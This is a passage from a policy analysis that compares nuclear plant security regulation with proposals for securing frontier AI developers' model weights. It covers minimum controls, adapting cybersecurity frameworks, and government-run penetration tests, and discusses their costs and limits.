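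In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed wider changes to the security rules. The NRC said in its announcement that the changes would replace prescriptive requirements with a "performance-based framework" aimed at credible risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. Both descriptions could turn out to be right, because the strictness of a performance-based rule depends on the attacker it assumes and the tests used to check compliance.

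### What frontier developers lack

No US regulator has defined an attacker that every frontier developer must be able to stop. Under the EU's code, each company initially chooses which attackers to defend against. Nuclear operators also need a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and no US agency has that power over AI developers.

A government would need inspectors as well. The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, about one for every two plants, and eight have less than a year's experience. They also inspect other things, such as fire protection, and rely on contractors for technical expertise. But they return to familiar systems, and they told the auditors that most plants' programmes had not changed significantly since 2021. Inspectors at a frontier developer might find new chips, software and models at each visit.

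Columbia University SIPA describes two further advantages of nuclear regulation. Regulators know the plants' risks and operations very well, and they can raise electricity rates if necessary, presumably to pay for security. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside a frontier developer, and a developer that spends heavily on security has to recover the cost in a competitive market.

Isolation is also easier for a reactor than for an AI developer. Plants cut their critical systems off from the internet and can still sell electricity. They protect the most sensitive systems with devices that let data flow only outward, so operators can read a plant's instruments from outside but an attacker has no network route for sending commands in. A developer has nearly the opposite problem, because it needs to keep the weights in while letting the model's answers out. A one-way device that let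 the answers out would let the weights out too, which is why the difference in size between them matters so much.

The comparison also fails for the strongest attackers. Under another US rule, 10 CFR 50.13, reactor operators do not have to build in measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The state is responsible for defence against such an enemy. A frontier developer aiming for SL5 would have to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services largely with its own resources. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted put a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI among their most important priorities, which suggests that they do not expect companies to manage alone.

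### A fixed minimum

One proposal would require every frontier developer to implement a short list of basic controls. This requirement could take effect quickly and would catch companies that had left obvious gaps. But meeting even a good minimum is little evidence that a company could stop the strongest attackers, and a company that meets it may still claim to be secure.

Gekker and colleagues propose standards specific enough for auditors to verify, and rank them among the ten most cost-effective priorities. They suggest starting with a grid of security objectives, such as isolation and redundancy, against the parts of an AI system. Each cell would show whether a control belongs there. For example, every system might need isolation between its software containers, while duplicate hardware might be practical only for critical infrastructure. The grid could reveal gaps in a list of controls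 before it became law, but it would not show how strong each control has to be, which nuclear operators and their inspectors still argue about.

### Adapting frameworks that already exist

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has made the most detailed case for building on existing frameworks. Its paper *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from defence in depth, the principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", a wording taken from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The paper covers misuse of models and other severe risks as well as theft.

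They describe three ways to check whether the layers cover enough:

| Approach | How it works | Starting point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Lists the kinds of work an organisation must do and the outcomes it should achieve | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Hard to set priorities or see which threats it covers |
| Lifecycle | Assigns safety and security work to each stage of building and running a model | Several models of AI development, with no consensus | Can miss work that runs through every stage, and does not focus on what other actors do |
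| Threat-based | Catalogues attackers' methods and matches defences to them | MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems | Covers only deliberate attacks |

Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach because it is the most developed. They argue that broad categories such as governance and insider security help against unforeseen threats, even as technology changes. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of lists going out of date. To show how the method works, they compared it with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found room for further commitments on governance, pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and monitoring and incident response after release.

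Proponents of adapting existing frameworks also recommend that NIST or an industry body write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, like the one NIST already has for federal computer systems. RAND's list has since supplied many of the controls needed for model weights. Adapting frameworks would therefore partly mean writing a good catalogue and letting companies choose from it.

The proposal's main weakness as a basis for law, as with other risk-based frameworks, is that the developer still decides how much risk to accept. Approval by a regulator would help, but the regulator would need to judge for itself how strong the attackers are.

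### A named attacker and a real test

The third proposal is to define the attacker and require developers to show that they can stop it. Gekker and colleagues include specifications for the most demanding mock attacks in their ten most cost-effective priorities. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agency teams test developers' infrastructure and private specialists try to corrupt the developers' models. Intelligence agencies probably have the best idea of what a foreign service would do, and they could use methods unavailable to commercial testers.

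The support for testing is partly self-interested. Three of the 12 people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells such tests to AI developers and governments, and two of the three co-founded it. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The rankings came from a small group, with 14 people in the workshop to score the priorities and seven others judging how hard each one would be.

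Cost limits which attackers a full test can imitate. The second-strongest attacker RAND describes has up to $10 million for an operation, so a government could in principle fund one such test at each of five developers for about $50 million. Imitating the strongest attacker at all five could cost up to $5 billion and take several years.

A cheaper method is to assume that part of the defence has already failed. Testers could start with an employee's account, control of a server or a secret software flaw, and try to steal a file of dummy weights. This would show whether the remaining layers can stop the theft, but not how likely an attacker is to reach that starting point.

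Passing a few tests would also be weaker evidence of security than it seems. If ten independent attempts all failed, each could still have had as much as a 26% chance of success, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. A foreign intelligence service can keep trying for years. Tests are more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that none remain, so a rule based on them would have to require developers to fix what the testers find and then be tested again.
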